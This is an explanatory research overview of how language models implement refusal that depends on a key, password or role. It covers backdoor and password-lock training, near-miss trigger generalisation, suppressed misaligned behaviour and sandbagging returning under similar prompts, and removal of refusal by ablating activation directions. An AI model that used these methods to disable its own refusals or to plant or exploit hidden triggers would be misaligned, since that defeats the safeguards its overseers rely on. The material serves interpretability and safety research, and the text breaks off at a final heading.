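# How language models implement refusal and compliance that depend on a trigger or credential

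## What is trigger-conditioned refusal, and how can researchers look for it inside a model?

In trigger-conditioned refusal, a language model refuses or answers a request depending on whether a particular feature, the trigger, appears in its input. A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its developers train it on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. Fine-tuning usually teaches the model to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help breaking into a computer. The model normally refuses these requests from everyone, but developers can also make refusal depend on a password, a secret key or a statement of the user's role. For example, the model might answer a pharmacist's question about prescription drugs but refuse the same question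 from a member of the public.

A trigger is any input feature that switches a model from one trained behaviour to another, such as a string of random characters, a date or a turn of phrase. A credential is a trigger that someone has installed to mark an authorised user. A backdoor is a trigger and its behaviour trained or edited into the weights (the numbers that make up the network), usually without the user's knowledge. A jailbreak backdoor makes the model comply with requests it otherwise refuses, and a refusal backdoor makes it refuse requests it otherwise answers. Other backdoors don't involve refusal. For example, Anthropic researchers built "sleeper agent" models in 2024 to write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. A password lock is fine-tuning that makes a model perform well only when the prompt contains a password. Without the password, the model typically gives a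 poor answer rather than openly refusing.

### One recipe for keys and backdoors

The same training can produce either a credential or a jailbreak backdoor. Someone collects restricted requests and makes two copies of each, one with a chosen string in front and one without. They then fine-tune the model to reply in full when the string is present and refuse when it is absent. Whether the string is an access key or an attack depends on who chose it, who knows about it, and whether the model's owner agreed to it. These facts lie outside the network and don't change the training procedure. In *SUDOLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) explicitly designed an access key for language models as a backdoor trigger.

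So research on backdoors is relevant to credentials, but its findings may not fully carry over. An attacker often has to slip a few poisoned examples into somebody else's data and wants the trigger to go unnoticed, whereas a developer installing a credential can use thousands of examples, including wrong keys that the model should reject. The two approaches may well produce mechanisms that differ in strength and tidiness, even where the behaviour looks the same.

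### Where a permission can sit

A company can treat some users differently without training a model to recognize them. It can check the user's account in ordinary software and decide which filters to run on the prompt and the answer, or it can train a second, more permissive model and let only approved users access it. It can also train one set of weights to behave differently when a credential appears in the input.

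Liu and colleagues argue for using a single set of weights. Separate versions multiply the work of training and upkeep. An outside filter can only pass or block answers the model has already written. Since an unrestricted model mixes public and restricted knowledge in its replies, the filter may leave an unauthorised user with nothing even when public knowledge would have been enough. The drawback of a single set of weights is that the network's check on a string is learned and therefore approximate, whereas a software check on an account is exact. But only the learned check raises the question of an internal mechanism, because with a filter or a second model the network has no credential to respond to.

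Commercial programmes that give verified users fewer refusals seem to rely mostly on filters and separate models. OpenAI started one such programme, Trusted Access for Cyber (since renamed Daybreak), in February 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) listed refusal training and automated classifiers (programs that flag suspicious text) as distinct safeguards. Three months later, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) said that approved defenders get "lower classifier-based refusals" and that OpenAI had trained a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, mainly to be more permissive.

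Figures for the next generation show how much each layer blocked. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the Daybreak Blue tier removes the system-level safeguards around GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of advanced requests, such as developing exploit chains, Sol completed 1.5% by default and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which was built on Sol and trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Daybreak Blue raised Sol's rate from 5% to 90% on the milder task of writing a proof-of-concept exploit. The system-level safeguards were therefore the obstacle to the milder work, while the obstacle to the advanced requests was in the model's weights, which OpenAI changed by training GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less.

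According to OpenAI's help page, approval reduces refusals only if Daybreak is also on for the request. API customers turn it on with a setting separate from the choice of model. OpenAI does not say there whether that setting is part of the model's input or only reconfigures the filters.

Anthropic's equivalent is its *Cyber Verification Program*. An earlier October 2026 version of the programme's page offered security professionals "reduced blocking classifiers". According to the current version, the programme has three access tiers and adjusts the safeguards by tier, but approved users may still encounter both model refusals and classifier blocks. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5, a model for selected cyber defenders, it described it as the same underlying model as the public Claude Fable 5, with safeguards lifted in some areas. The mention of classifiers suggests filters around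 the model. None of this wording implies that the model receives the user's tier.

The closest deployed example of a condition trained into a model's weights makes the model stricter. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with an adjusted refusal boundary, which rules out most of the dual-use cyber help that the standard boundary allows, and applies a more conservative boundary to accounts it assesses as higher risk. It also trained the model to behave more strictly with users known or predicted to be under 18. OpenAI describes the effect but not the signal that switches the boundary, which could be a line in the prompt, a special token, or something else. Outside researchers therefore study the question mostly on open models they have altered themselves.

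### Four prompts

Suppose a company runs one model for all its staff and has fine-tuned it to accept a key, the string "harbor-42-quill", in the system prompt, which is the text that the operator places ahead of the user's message. When the key is absent, a neutral string of the same length replaces it, so that the key's presence doesn't change the prompt's length. The harmless request is to explain what a firewall does, and the restricted request is to write a working exploit for a published software flaw. Combining the two requests with the two strings gives four prompts, and the correct behaviour for each is as follows.

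| | Key absent | Key present |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | Answer | Answer, no differently |
| Restricted request | Refuse | Answer |

Only one of the four prompts, the restricted request without the key, should produce a refusal. The harmless request with the key provides most of the design's value. If researchers compared only the two restricted prompts, the key and compliance would always occur together, so they couldn't tell which one a difference inside the network reflected. The model should comply with the harmless request with or without the key, so a difference between those two prompts would reflect the key rather than compliance.

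The four prompts also show why correct outputs leave the mechanism open. Let *r* be 1 for a restricted request and 0 for a harmless one, let *c* be 1 when the key is present and 0 when it is absent, and suppose the model refuses whenever some internal score exceeds one half. Consider two candidate scores:

- *r* − *c*, in which the key pushes every prompt away from refusal, whatever the request
- *r*(1 − *c*), in which the key matters only when the request is restricted

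Subtraction and the conditional rule both give the right behaviour in all four cases. Their scores differ only for the harmless request with the key, which scores −1 under subtraction and 0 under the conditional rule. The model answers either way, so the difference doesn't show in its behaviour. A real network need not follow either formula exactly, but under subtraction the credential acts through the ordinary refusal signal, while under the conditional rule something has to combine the key with the type of request.

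### Tools for looking inside

Nearly all current language models are transformers. As a transformer reads a prompt, it keeps a running vector, often several thousand numbers long, at each token. This vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back in, so the vector leaving a layer equals the vector that entered plus whatever the layer contributed. The numbers at a given layer and token are the activations. At the last token of the prompt, the final layer's residual stream fixes the odds for the first word of the reply. If the model opens with its refusal, the restricted prompt without the key must differ from the other three by that point. (A model that reasons at length before answering may settle the matter later.)

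The key is in the system prompt, many tokens before the reply. In a standard transformer, only attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the key can influence the reply only through them. The route may be indirect. For example, one head might copy information about the key to the tokens of the request, and another might move the combined information to the end of the prompt.

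A direction is a vector in activation space along which some property of the input or behaviour varies. Researchers usually find one by averaging the activations over many prompts that have the property and subtracting the average over many that lack it. For the key, comparing harmless prompts with and without it is cleaner, because the model's behaviour is the same on both. Researchers find the direction for ordinary refusal in the same way, by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, both without a key.

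Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without naming the property in advance. An SAE is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called features. With luck, one feature is active on both prompts with the key and inactive on the other two, while another is active only on a restricted request without the key. The SAE may instead spread the key over several features, or have no feature for it because the string is so rare.

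A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. It multiplies each number in the activation vector by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. A researcher could train one to tell prompts with the key from prompts without it, then test it on requests that were not in the training data. A common score is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

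Researchers can also change the activations and observe how the model's behavior changes. One way is ablation, which removes part of the activations. To ablate a direction *d* of length 1, the researcher replaces each activation vector *x* with *x* − (*x*·*d*)*d*, which removes only the part of *x* that lies along *d*. If *d* carries the key's effect, the model should now refuse the restricted prompt even when the key is present. Researchers can also ablate an attention head by setting its output to zero or to its average.

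Steering adds or subtracts a multiple of a direction to or from the model's activations. Adding the key's direction while the model reads the restricted prompt without the key should make it answer as if the key were there.

Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. The researcher runs the restricted prompt with the key and saves the activations, then runs the prompt without the key and overwrites the activations at one layer and token with the saved values. If the model now answers, the difference at that position was enough to change the outcome. Repeating this across layers, tokens and heads shows where the key's influence is carried through the model. As a check, the researcher can patch between the harmless prompts, which should cause no visible change.

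### Reading a property is not the same as finding it in use

A probe that detects the key perfectly is weak evidence about mechanism, because the key is in the input. The activations at its tokens differ from those at the neutral string even before the first layer, and attention tends to spread some trace of that difference to later tokens. A probe might therefore do just as well on a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning, when the string had no special meaning. Running the probe on that copy is a simple control. If the score is the same, the probe is detecting the string rather than the permission the fine-tuned model associates with it.

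In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how probing studies between 2016 and 2019 found many kinds of information in models' activations. They caution that researchers must think carefully about what they can conclude from its presence. Information can be present as a by-product that no later layer uses. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to change it and see the behaviour change.

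Interventions can also mislead researchers. Ablation can break a model in a way that looks like refusal, and it can miss a real cause when another component compensates for the one removed. Steering with a large enough vector can push activations into a range that no actual prompt produces, which shows what could change the output but not what normally does. Patching is less prone to this problem because the copied values come from a real run, but a single patch may copy much more than information about the key. A claim about mechanism is better supported when removing the direction a probe reads changes the model's response to the restricted prompt with the key but not its responses to the other three prompts.

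### What "separate" could mean

A credential mechanism might be separate from ordinary refusal because it uses a different direction, because it uses different components, or because researchers can remove it without affecting ordinary refusal. A model can easily meet one of these criteria but not another.

The key and refusal have separate directions if their vectors point different ways. The standard measure is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, −1 when they are opposite and 0 when they are at right angles. A cosine near zero is easy to over-interpret, because almost any two unrelated vectors would have one. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two vectors picked at random typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. A cosine near zero also does not rule out that the key affects refusal, since a later layer can read the key's direction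 and write to the refusal direction.

Key detection and refusal use separate components if the attention heads and other parts that respond to the key are not the ones that turn a restricted request into a refusal. Researchers can test this with patching and ablation. Whether the components are separate doesn't determine whether the directions are. Heads that handle only the key could write along the refusal direction with the sign reversed, as in the subtraction case above, and a single head could write to two unrelated directions.

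"Removable without side effects" is the most demanding sense, and it concerns the model's behaviour more than its internal structure. After the removal, the model should refuse the restricted prompt with or without the key, answer both harmless prompts as it did before, and perform no worse on unrelated work. If it starts to refuse harmless requests, or to answer restricted requests without the key, the intervention has also affected components that ordinary refusal needs.

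## How strictly does a trained model check its credential?

A learned check on a key is only approximate, and it may amount to a tendency to answer in contexts that resemble those where training favoured an answer. How loose the check is affects what researchers should look for inside the network, because a mechanism that detects ten particular tokens may differ from one that responds to any odd string. Most evidence so far comes from behavioural tests, in which researchers train a condition into a model, vary the context and count the mistakes.

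### Training a key into the weights

The most direct case is SudoLM, in which Liu and colleagues designed the access key as a backdoor trigger. They drew ten random token IDs from the model's vocabulary and decoded them into text, which gives a string of word fragments that no user would type by accident. An authorised user puts this string in the system prompt, and the position matters. In one example, a model trained with the key in the user's message treated it as a garbled mix of languages and tried to decipher it.

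The model is trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of replies to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. For a public request, or a restricted request with the key, the preferred reply is a detailed answer and the rejected reply is a refusal. For a restricted request without the key, the preference is reversed.

DPO compares the model in training, *f*, with a frozen copy from before the training, *f*₀. Write *k* for the key, *x* for the request, *y*⁺ for the preferred reply and *y*⁻ for the rejected one. The loss for a restricted request is

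−log σ( β log [*f*(*y*⁺ | *k*, *x*) / *f*₀(*y*⁺ | *k*, *x*)] − β log [*f*(*y*⁻ | *k*, *x*) / *f*₀(*y*⁻ | *k*, *x*)] )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β controls how far the model may drift from the frozen copy. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the rejected reply to the preferred one, relative to the copy. Public requests get the same loss without *k*, and the total is the sum of the two parts. The formula shows restricted requests only with the key, but the description of the data includes the flipped pairs too. That description mentions no public requests with the key and no restricted requests with a wrong key. So training covers three of the four prompts in the firewall example and leaves the harmless request with the key to generalisation.

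Liu and colleagues trained two sizes of Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters) and Llama 3 8B on two tasks. In one, the key unlocked all medical questions, and the models chose correctly between answering and refusing in at least 99.7% of cases. In the other, the models first memorised facts about 200 invented authors, and questions about 20 of them then required the key. Accuracy was 94.8% to 98.1%, but a model that ignored the key and answered everything would have scored 90.9%, because most of the test questions were about unprotected authors.

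The reported precision and recall give a better figure. They imply that, without the key, the smaller Llama 2 answered about 69 of the 400 questions about protected authors (17%), Llama 3 about 43 (11%) and the larger Llama 2 about 5. The same calculation gives less than 1% for the medical task. Since there was no key to misread, the models probably failed to recognise that the author was protected. It is easier to learn to recognise a whole subject, such as medicine, than 20 names out of 200.

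The lock reduced general ability only slightly. On medical questions, Llama 3 with the key scored 92.5, against 91.8 for a copy fine-tuned on the same material without a lock. Its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 65.2 to 63.9, with or without the key. So the key doesn't seem to affect ordinary answers, even though training apparently never paired the two.

To test robustness, Liu and colleagues generated ten wrong keys at each of three lengths (5, 10 and 20 random tokens). The models refused every restricted request, and the paper concludes that access requires an exact match. The test doesn't establish this, because a random string shares almost nothing with the real key.

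The result shows that the models don't unlock for just any gibberish, but it is still unknown whether they would accept a near-copy of the key.

The perfect refusal rate that Liu and colleagues report for wrong keys on both tasks is also odd, because two of the three models answered 11% and 17% of the protected questions when given no key. A wrong key may make refusal more likely than no key does, or the two tests may have counted refusals differently.

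### A secret prompt that triggers refusal

The same construction works in reverse, with a trigger for refusal. *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) addresses a risk for companies that let customers fine-tune their models, which is that a customer's data can remove the refusals. In the paper's test, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 95% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, up from 3% before.

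One defence adds 11 training examples of harmful questions with safe replies, each beginning with a secret prompt of 150 random tokens. After deployment, the provider puts the same tokens before every request. One model trained this way answered 3.6% of harmful questions, compared with 34.9% when the 11 examples had no secret prompt. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figures were 14.9% and 60.0%.

When Wang and colleagues added the secret prompt to the model trained on the plain examples, the rate of harmful answers barely changed (33.1%). When they removed the prompt from the model trained with it, that model answered 26.2% of harmful questions, still far below 95%. By this measure, about three quarters of the recovered refusals didn't depend on the trigger, so training with a trigger also changed how the model refused without one.

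Strictness matters much less here than it does for SudoLM. The provider supplies the trigger on every request, so the model doesn't need to distinguish it from similar strings, and it does no harm if those strings also make the model refuse harmful requests. If a model accepted strings similar to an access key, it would give restricted answers to people who don't have the key.

### Permissions the model has to read

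A company with many user roles can't easily train a model to recognize a separate secret string for each one, but it can write the user's permissions into the prompt and train the model to apply them. Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, tested this on database assistants, which turn English questions into SQL database queries. Each database had four roles, with access to different tables and columns. The model saw the policy and the user's identity, and had to write the query or deny access.

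One study compared three designs for enforcing an access policy on database queries: a single prompt that asked the model to decide and answer, a pair of models in which one wrote the query and the other checked it against the policy, and a model fine-tuned on examples of permitted and denied requests. On databases from the same collection as its training data, a fine-tuned Mistral 7B did best, with an F1 score for refusals (which combines precision and recall) of 0.93, against 0.88 for the best two-model system. On a second collection, with longer policies, the fine-tuned model's score fell to 0.66, while the best two-model system scored 0.85.

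Policy length made a large difference on that second collection. These are the false-permit rates, the share of forbidden requests that each system let through:

| Design | Short policy | Medium policy | Long policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, GPT-4o-mini | 12.8% | 22.8% | 19.2% |
| Writer and checker, both GPT-4o-mini | 5.5% | 17.3% | 33.0% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 8.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |

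The long-policy figures may be unreliable. The paper also gives the writer and checker a refusal recall of 0.974 on long policies, which would mean a false-permit rate below 3% rather than the reported 33%. The fine-tuned model's F1 score is higher than both its precision and its recall, which is impossible. The general decline with length is more believable than any single number, because F1 fell for all three designs.

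Smaller models sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then produced the forbidden query anyway. A test that checked only for the refusal phrase would have missed these failures.

In *Chain-of-Authorization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the model write out its decision before it answers. The system prompt contains permission labels. The model states which permission the request needs, then which permission the user has, then whether they match, and then replies or refuses. The training data covers three cases: users with the right permission, users with a valid permission for something else, and members of the public with none.

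A valid credential for the wrong subject can be harder for a model to reject than a missing one. Li and colleagues tested both cases on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. When users had a valid label for the wrong subject, a comparison model based on SudoLM let through between 79% and 100% of requests, depending on the underlying model, while Chain-of-Authorization let through at most 0.14%. When users had no permission at all, the comparison model let through 4% to 18%. Chain-of-Authorization let through none on two models and 6.5% on the smallest, Qwen3-1.7B.

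The comparison model used permission labels, so this comparison doesn't test SudoLM's secret key. The model also performed poorly. With the correct permission, its Llama version answered only 24% of the hazardous-knowledge questions correctly, against 48% for the model before any fine-tuning. Still, a model that refuses most people without a permission but accepts nearly everyone with the wrong one has probably learned to check for the presence of a label rather than its content.

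Li and colleagues also tested whether the written decision affects the reply. In Qwen3-1.7B, they inserted a false judgement into the model's reasoning about requests from authorised users, such as a mismatch where the permission was valid, and refusals rose from 0% to 100%. So the reply follows the written decision, at least when that decision is to refuse. In Llama 3.1 8B, two-dimensional maps of the activations show authorised and mismatched requests overlapping at the end of the prompt and separating by the end of the written reasoning. These maps can miss a difference that a linear probe would detect, but the result suggests that monitors for this kind of model should check activations after the reasoning as well as before it.

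The two studies suggest different conclusions about external checking. Klisura and colleagues found that a separate checker performed better on unfamiliar databases, and they recommend keeping one when sensitive data is involved. Li and colleagues compared their method, Chain-of-Authorization, with a small classifier that identifies the subject of a question. With three subjects, authorised users' accuracy was at most about 2.5 points lower with the classifier than with ordinary fine-tuning. With 57 subjects, it was 13 to 14 points lower with the classifier and 3 to 10 points lower with Chain-of-Authorization.

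But in both comparisons, the external checker was itself a trained model. Klisura and colleagues also had an exact checker, a conventional program that compared the tables and columns a question needs with the role's permissions. They used it to produce the correct answers for the test. Where permissions are that explicit, ordinary software can enforce them regardless of what the language model has learned.

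### The exact key or a region around it

Several rules fit the same training data. Suppose a model sees restricted requests only with the exact key or with none. Each rule below would give it a perfect training score:

| Rule the model might learn | No key | Exact key | Random string | Key with one token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer if the whole key is present | Refuse | Answer | Refuse | Refuse |
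| Answer if most of the key is present | Refuse | Answer | Refuse | Answer |
| Answer if any odd string is present | Refuse | Answer | Answer | Answer |

SudoLM's robustness test is evidence against the last rule but can't distinguish between the first two. Only tests with near-miss credentials can do that, and training without them doesn't particularly favor the strictest rule.

Research on backdoors suggests that models often learn something broader than the exact trigger. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) describes a small classifier trained to change its verdict when a specific citation of an internet standard appeared. Other citations from the same series had the same effect 96% of the time, but similar-looking citations of other standards did so only 17% of the time. A second trigger, worded like an administrator's authorisation, still worked after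 some changes of wording but not others. When Lelle repeated the first experiment on a different base model, the classifier relied on a different word in the phrase. The training data alone therefore doesn't determine which part of a credential a model will rely on.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that altered trigger words still worked. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) found that password-locked models were similarly insensitive to the exact password.

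Training on near-miss examples narrows the range of inputs that set off the behaviour. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) used triggers made of several parts, which were supposed to work only when every part was in its proper place. Without enough counterexamples, incomplete triggers also worked. The training needed both counterexamples with only some of the parts and counterexamples with the parts in the wrong places. For a credential, the equivalent would be wrong keys that resemble the real one, expired keys, and valid keys for other roles, all paired with refusals.

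Training can include only a sample of the possible near misses. A ten-token key from Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 320,000 variants that differ in one token and about 46 billion that differ in two. How the model treats variants it wasn't trained on again depends on how it generalises.

### Suppressed behaviour that returns in similar contexts

Models can also learn a condition that nobody intended. Fine-tuning on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three remedies in *Conditional misalignment*. All three could make models look well behaved on standard questions, but the bad behaviour returned when the prompt resembled the training data.

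One remedy was to mix the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But with a system prompt that specified a code-like answer format, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22% of the time. Another remedy, further training on 10,000 good examples, worked much better. It reduced the rate under the code-like prompt to about 0.4%, though that was still ten times the rate without the prompt.

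The third remedy, inoculation prompting, is the closest to a credential. During training, the developer adds a system prompt that requests or excuses the bad behaviour, in the hope that the model will tie the behaviour to that prompt, and then leaves the prompt out when the model is in use. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on data that leads GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Most inoculated models rarely or never did so without a system prompt, but did so almost every time when the inoculation prompt was restored.

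Prompts with similar wording often revived the persona as well, and so did some with the opposite meaning. Under one such prompt, the rate ranged from 0% to 90% across training runs that differed only in their random seed. With a different inoculation prompt, the persona returned only under prompts very close to it. None of these models had training examples that marked the neighbouring prompts as wrong, and the behaviour was not refusal, so the figures don't carry over to access keys. But they do show that the same general method can produce a narrow trigger or a wide one.

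Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, looked for what makes a prompt an effective trigger. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on harmful advice, with an inoculation prompt, and then tried 18 system prompts. For each system prompt *t*, they recorded the activations *h*(*q*, *t*) at the last token before the reply, over a set of questions *q*. They compared these with μ, the average activations on the inoculated training examples:

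similarity(*t*) = average over *q* of cos( *h*(*q*, *t*), μ )

The researchers used separate questions to measure how often each system prompt brought the behaviour back. Ranking the prompts by activation similarity closely matched ranking them by this measure, with a Spearman correlation (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) of 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger. Ranking them by text similarity gave correlations of 0.67 and 0.51. In a second test, where the suppressed behaviour was writing in capital letters, activation similarity gave 0.90 and 0.92, while text similarity gave slightly negative correlations.

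If access keys work the same way, a model unlocks when a prompt's activations fall within a certain region, so two prompts with unrelated wording could both unlock it. But the evidence is only correlational, and Kwon and colleagues chose the layer with the highest correlation, which tends to exaggerate the result. For capital letters, that layer was at the end of the network, where activations largely reflect the word the model is about to write, so similarity there may partly measure the behaviour itself. This is less of a concern for harmful advice, where the result came from middle layers. Patching activations from the training context into a run with a neutral prompt would be a more direct test.

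### Why a learned condition gives no guarantee

Password software usually stores a scrambled form of the password, called a hash, and compares it with the hash of whatever the user enters. Changing one letter produces a completely different hash, so the software rejects a nearly correct password just as it rejects a random one. Engineers can also calculate the odds of a lucky guess. For a ten-token key from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, an exact check accepts one of about 10⁴⁵ possible values.

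That number is of little use for judging a trained model, because nobody knows how many strings the model accepts. Testing can find errors but can't show that none remain. Even if all 30 of SudoLM's random wrong keys fail, the model could still accept several percent of random strings. The true share may be far smaller, but tests of this size can't establish a rate close to one in 10⁴⁵. Larger and newer models might make fewer mistakes than the ones in these studies, but measuring a lower error rate still wouldn't prove that they make none.

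A trained lock also differs from encryption in that the restricted knowledge is still in the model's weights when it refuses, whereas encrypted data is unreadable without the key. El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, argue that because password locks and SudoLM both take the credential as ordinary input, someone who holds the weights can retrain the model to behave as if it were unlocked.

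Their alternative keeps the key out of the prompt. The key instead specifies how to rearrange about 5% of the model's weights, and the restricted ability appears only in the rearranged model. In a test with 400 invented facts, the rearranged model recalled all of them and the public one recalled none. They have built it only at 180 and 650 million parameters, and experiments support its resistance to attack, but there is no proof. In *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)*, Khan (2025) uses software that scrambles the model's final activations unless the user supplies the right key for the role. In both designs a fixed operation, not learned behaviour, applies the key, so the model doesn't have to recognise it.

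## Is ordinary refusal controlled by a single direction?

A key that unlocks a restricted request has to stop the model from refusing it, so how the key works depends partly on how refusal works without one. The standard account comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In each of 13 open chat models, they found one direction in the residual stream that could turn refusal off when removed and on when added. Later studies mostly support the claim that one direction can control refusal of harmful requests, but dispute the further claim that refusal consists of that direction alone.

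### Finding the direction

The 13 models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, Arditi and colleagues recorded activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, using only the tokens that the chat format inserts between the user's instruction and the reply. These tokens are the same for every prompt, and the model has processed the whole request by the time it reaches them.

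At each of these token positions *i* and each layer *l*, they computed a difference in means:

*r*(*i*, *l*) = average activation on harmful prompts − average activation on harmless prompts

A model with 32 layers and five such tokens would have 160 candidate vectors. The researchers tested each candidate on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions, looking for one that stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, while changing other behaviour as little as possible. The refusal direction is therefore the best performer among many candidates, though the researchers ran the final tests on instructions they had not used to choose it.

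To test whether refusal needs the direction, the researchers ablated it at every layer and every token while the models responded to 100 harmful instructions. Models that had refused nearly all of them largely stopped refusing. To test whether the direction is enough to cause refusal, they added *r* at the layer it came from, at every token, on 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse those too. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

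This is much better evidence than a probe could give, because the interventions both suppressed and induced refusal. Arditi and colleagues still call their work more of an existence proof than a careful study of how to extract the direction, and they note that their finding may not hold for larger or newer models.

### A worked example

Suppose the residual stream held only two numbers per token. The average activation is (4, 6) on harmful prompts and (1, 2) on harmless ones, so the difference *r* is (3, 4). Dividing *r* by its length, 5, gives the direction *d* = (0.6, 0.8).

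We can measure how strongly an activation expresses *d* by multiplying each of its numbers by the matching number in *d* and adding the results. The harmful average scores 4 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.8 = 7.2, and the harmless average scores 2.2. Suppose later layers make the model refuse whenever the score is above 5.

One harmful prompt has the activation (3, 7) and a score of 7.4, so the model refuses. Ablation subtracts 7.4 × *d*, which is (4.44, 5.92), and leaves (−1.44, 1.08). The score is now 0, so the model answers. What remains is the part of the activation at right angles to *d*, which still contains the other information the model has computed about the prompt, such as its topic.

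A harmless prompt with the activation (2, 1) scores 2, so the model answers it. Adding *r* gives (5, 5), which scores 7, so the model refuses.

### What the direction stands for

Models refuse the harmful prompts and answer the harmless ones, so the difference in means could reflect the harm, the refusal or both. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger". Other researchers have since reported separate representations of harmfulness and refusal.

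How strongly a question activates the refusal direction can depend on its format as well as its subject. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, gave Llama 3.1 8B the same hazardous questions in open-ended and multiple-choice form. For questions that the model usually refused in open-ended form, the cosine similarity between its activations and the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 in that form. In multiple-choice form it was below 0.04, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts, and the model picked an answer. The effect was much weaker in Qwen3 8B.

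The direction also doesn't seem to capture every refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared harmless requests that Gemma 2 9B wrongly refused with harmless requests that it answered. Because both sets are harmless, the difference between them should come closer to refusal alone. The resulting direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10 with the usual one. This direction is less stable because the model wrongly refuses few harmless requests, but the difference between the two directions is large. The usual method probably captures a good deal about harm along with refusal.

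### Cones of directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) asked whether other directions would work as well. They studied seven models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The difference in means can be a poor way to find such directions. In Qwen2.5 7B, only one candidate vector reliably caused refusal with acceptably small side effects.

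Instead of averaging activations, they started from a random vector and improved it by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to reduce an error. The error was low when three things held:

- removing the vector made the model answer harmful requests
- adding it made the model refuse harmless requests
- removing it left the answers to harmless requests unchanged

The resulting vectors controlled refusal about as well as the difference in means, with fewer side effects. For example, removing the difference-in-means direction from Qwen2.5 14B lowered its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 70.8 to 63.3. Removing the trained direction lowered it only to 67.9. The difference-in-means direction evidently includes something that isn't needed to control refusal.

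The researchers then searched for whole regions of directions that work. Take *n* vectors *b*₁ to *b*ₙ, each of length 1 and all at right angles to one another. The cone they span contains every vector of the form

λ₁*b*₁ + λ₂*b*₂ + … + λₙ*b*ₙ, where no λ is negative and at least one is above zero

With two vectors, the cone is the quarter of a plane between them. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. They checked each cone by ablating 256 randomly drawn directions from it, one at a time. The least effective directions became much worse as the number of dimensions rose, especially in small models, so a five-dimensional cone in a small model contains many directions that barely work. In Gemma 2 2B, adding dimensions beyond four brought no further benefit.

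Several refusal directions at right angles to each other may still be part of one mechanism. Removing one direction, *v*, from an activation leaves the activation's component along another, *w*, unchanged at that layer. But the next layer computes from the altered activation, so its output along *w* may differ. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction at right angles to the difference in means and found that removing either one weakened the other in later layers.

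They therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions are independent in this sense if removing one doesn't change the cosine between the other and the activations at any of the layers checked. They still found several independent directions that affect refusal, though each new one tended to be less effective than the one before. In Gemma 2 2B, each additional direction removed increased the effect, and removing four or more together had a larger effect than removing the difference in means. This suggests that the directions act on partly different processes.

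However, a search for any direction that can control refusal may find ones the model seldom uses. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that specially optimised text could reduce the activity of one independent direction, so inputs can affect it, but ordinary prompts may not. They also trained all their directions on the same example replies, which they had produced using the difference-in-means direction.

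Refusal also seems to span several dimensions in newer models. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, used a method that needs less compute to find multi-dimensional refusal subspaces in Qwen 2.5 and in Qwen 3, a reasoning model. It is still unclear how the subspaces found by different methods relate to one another.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

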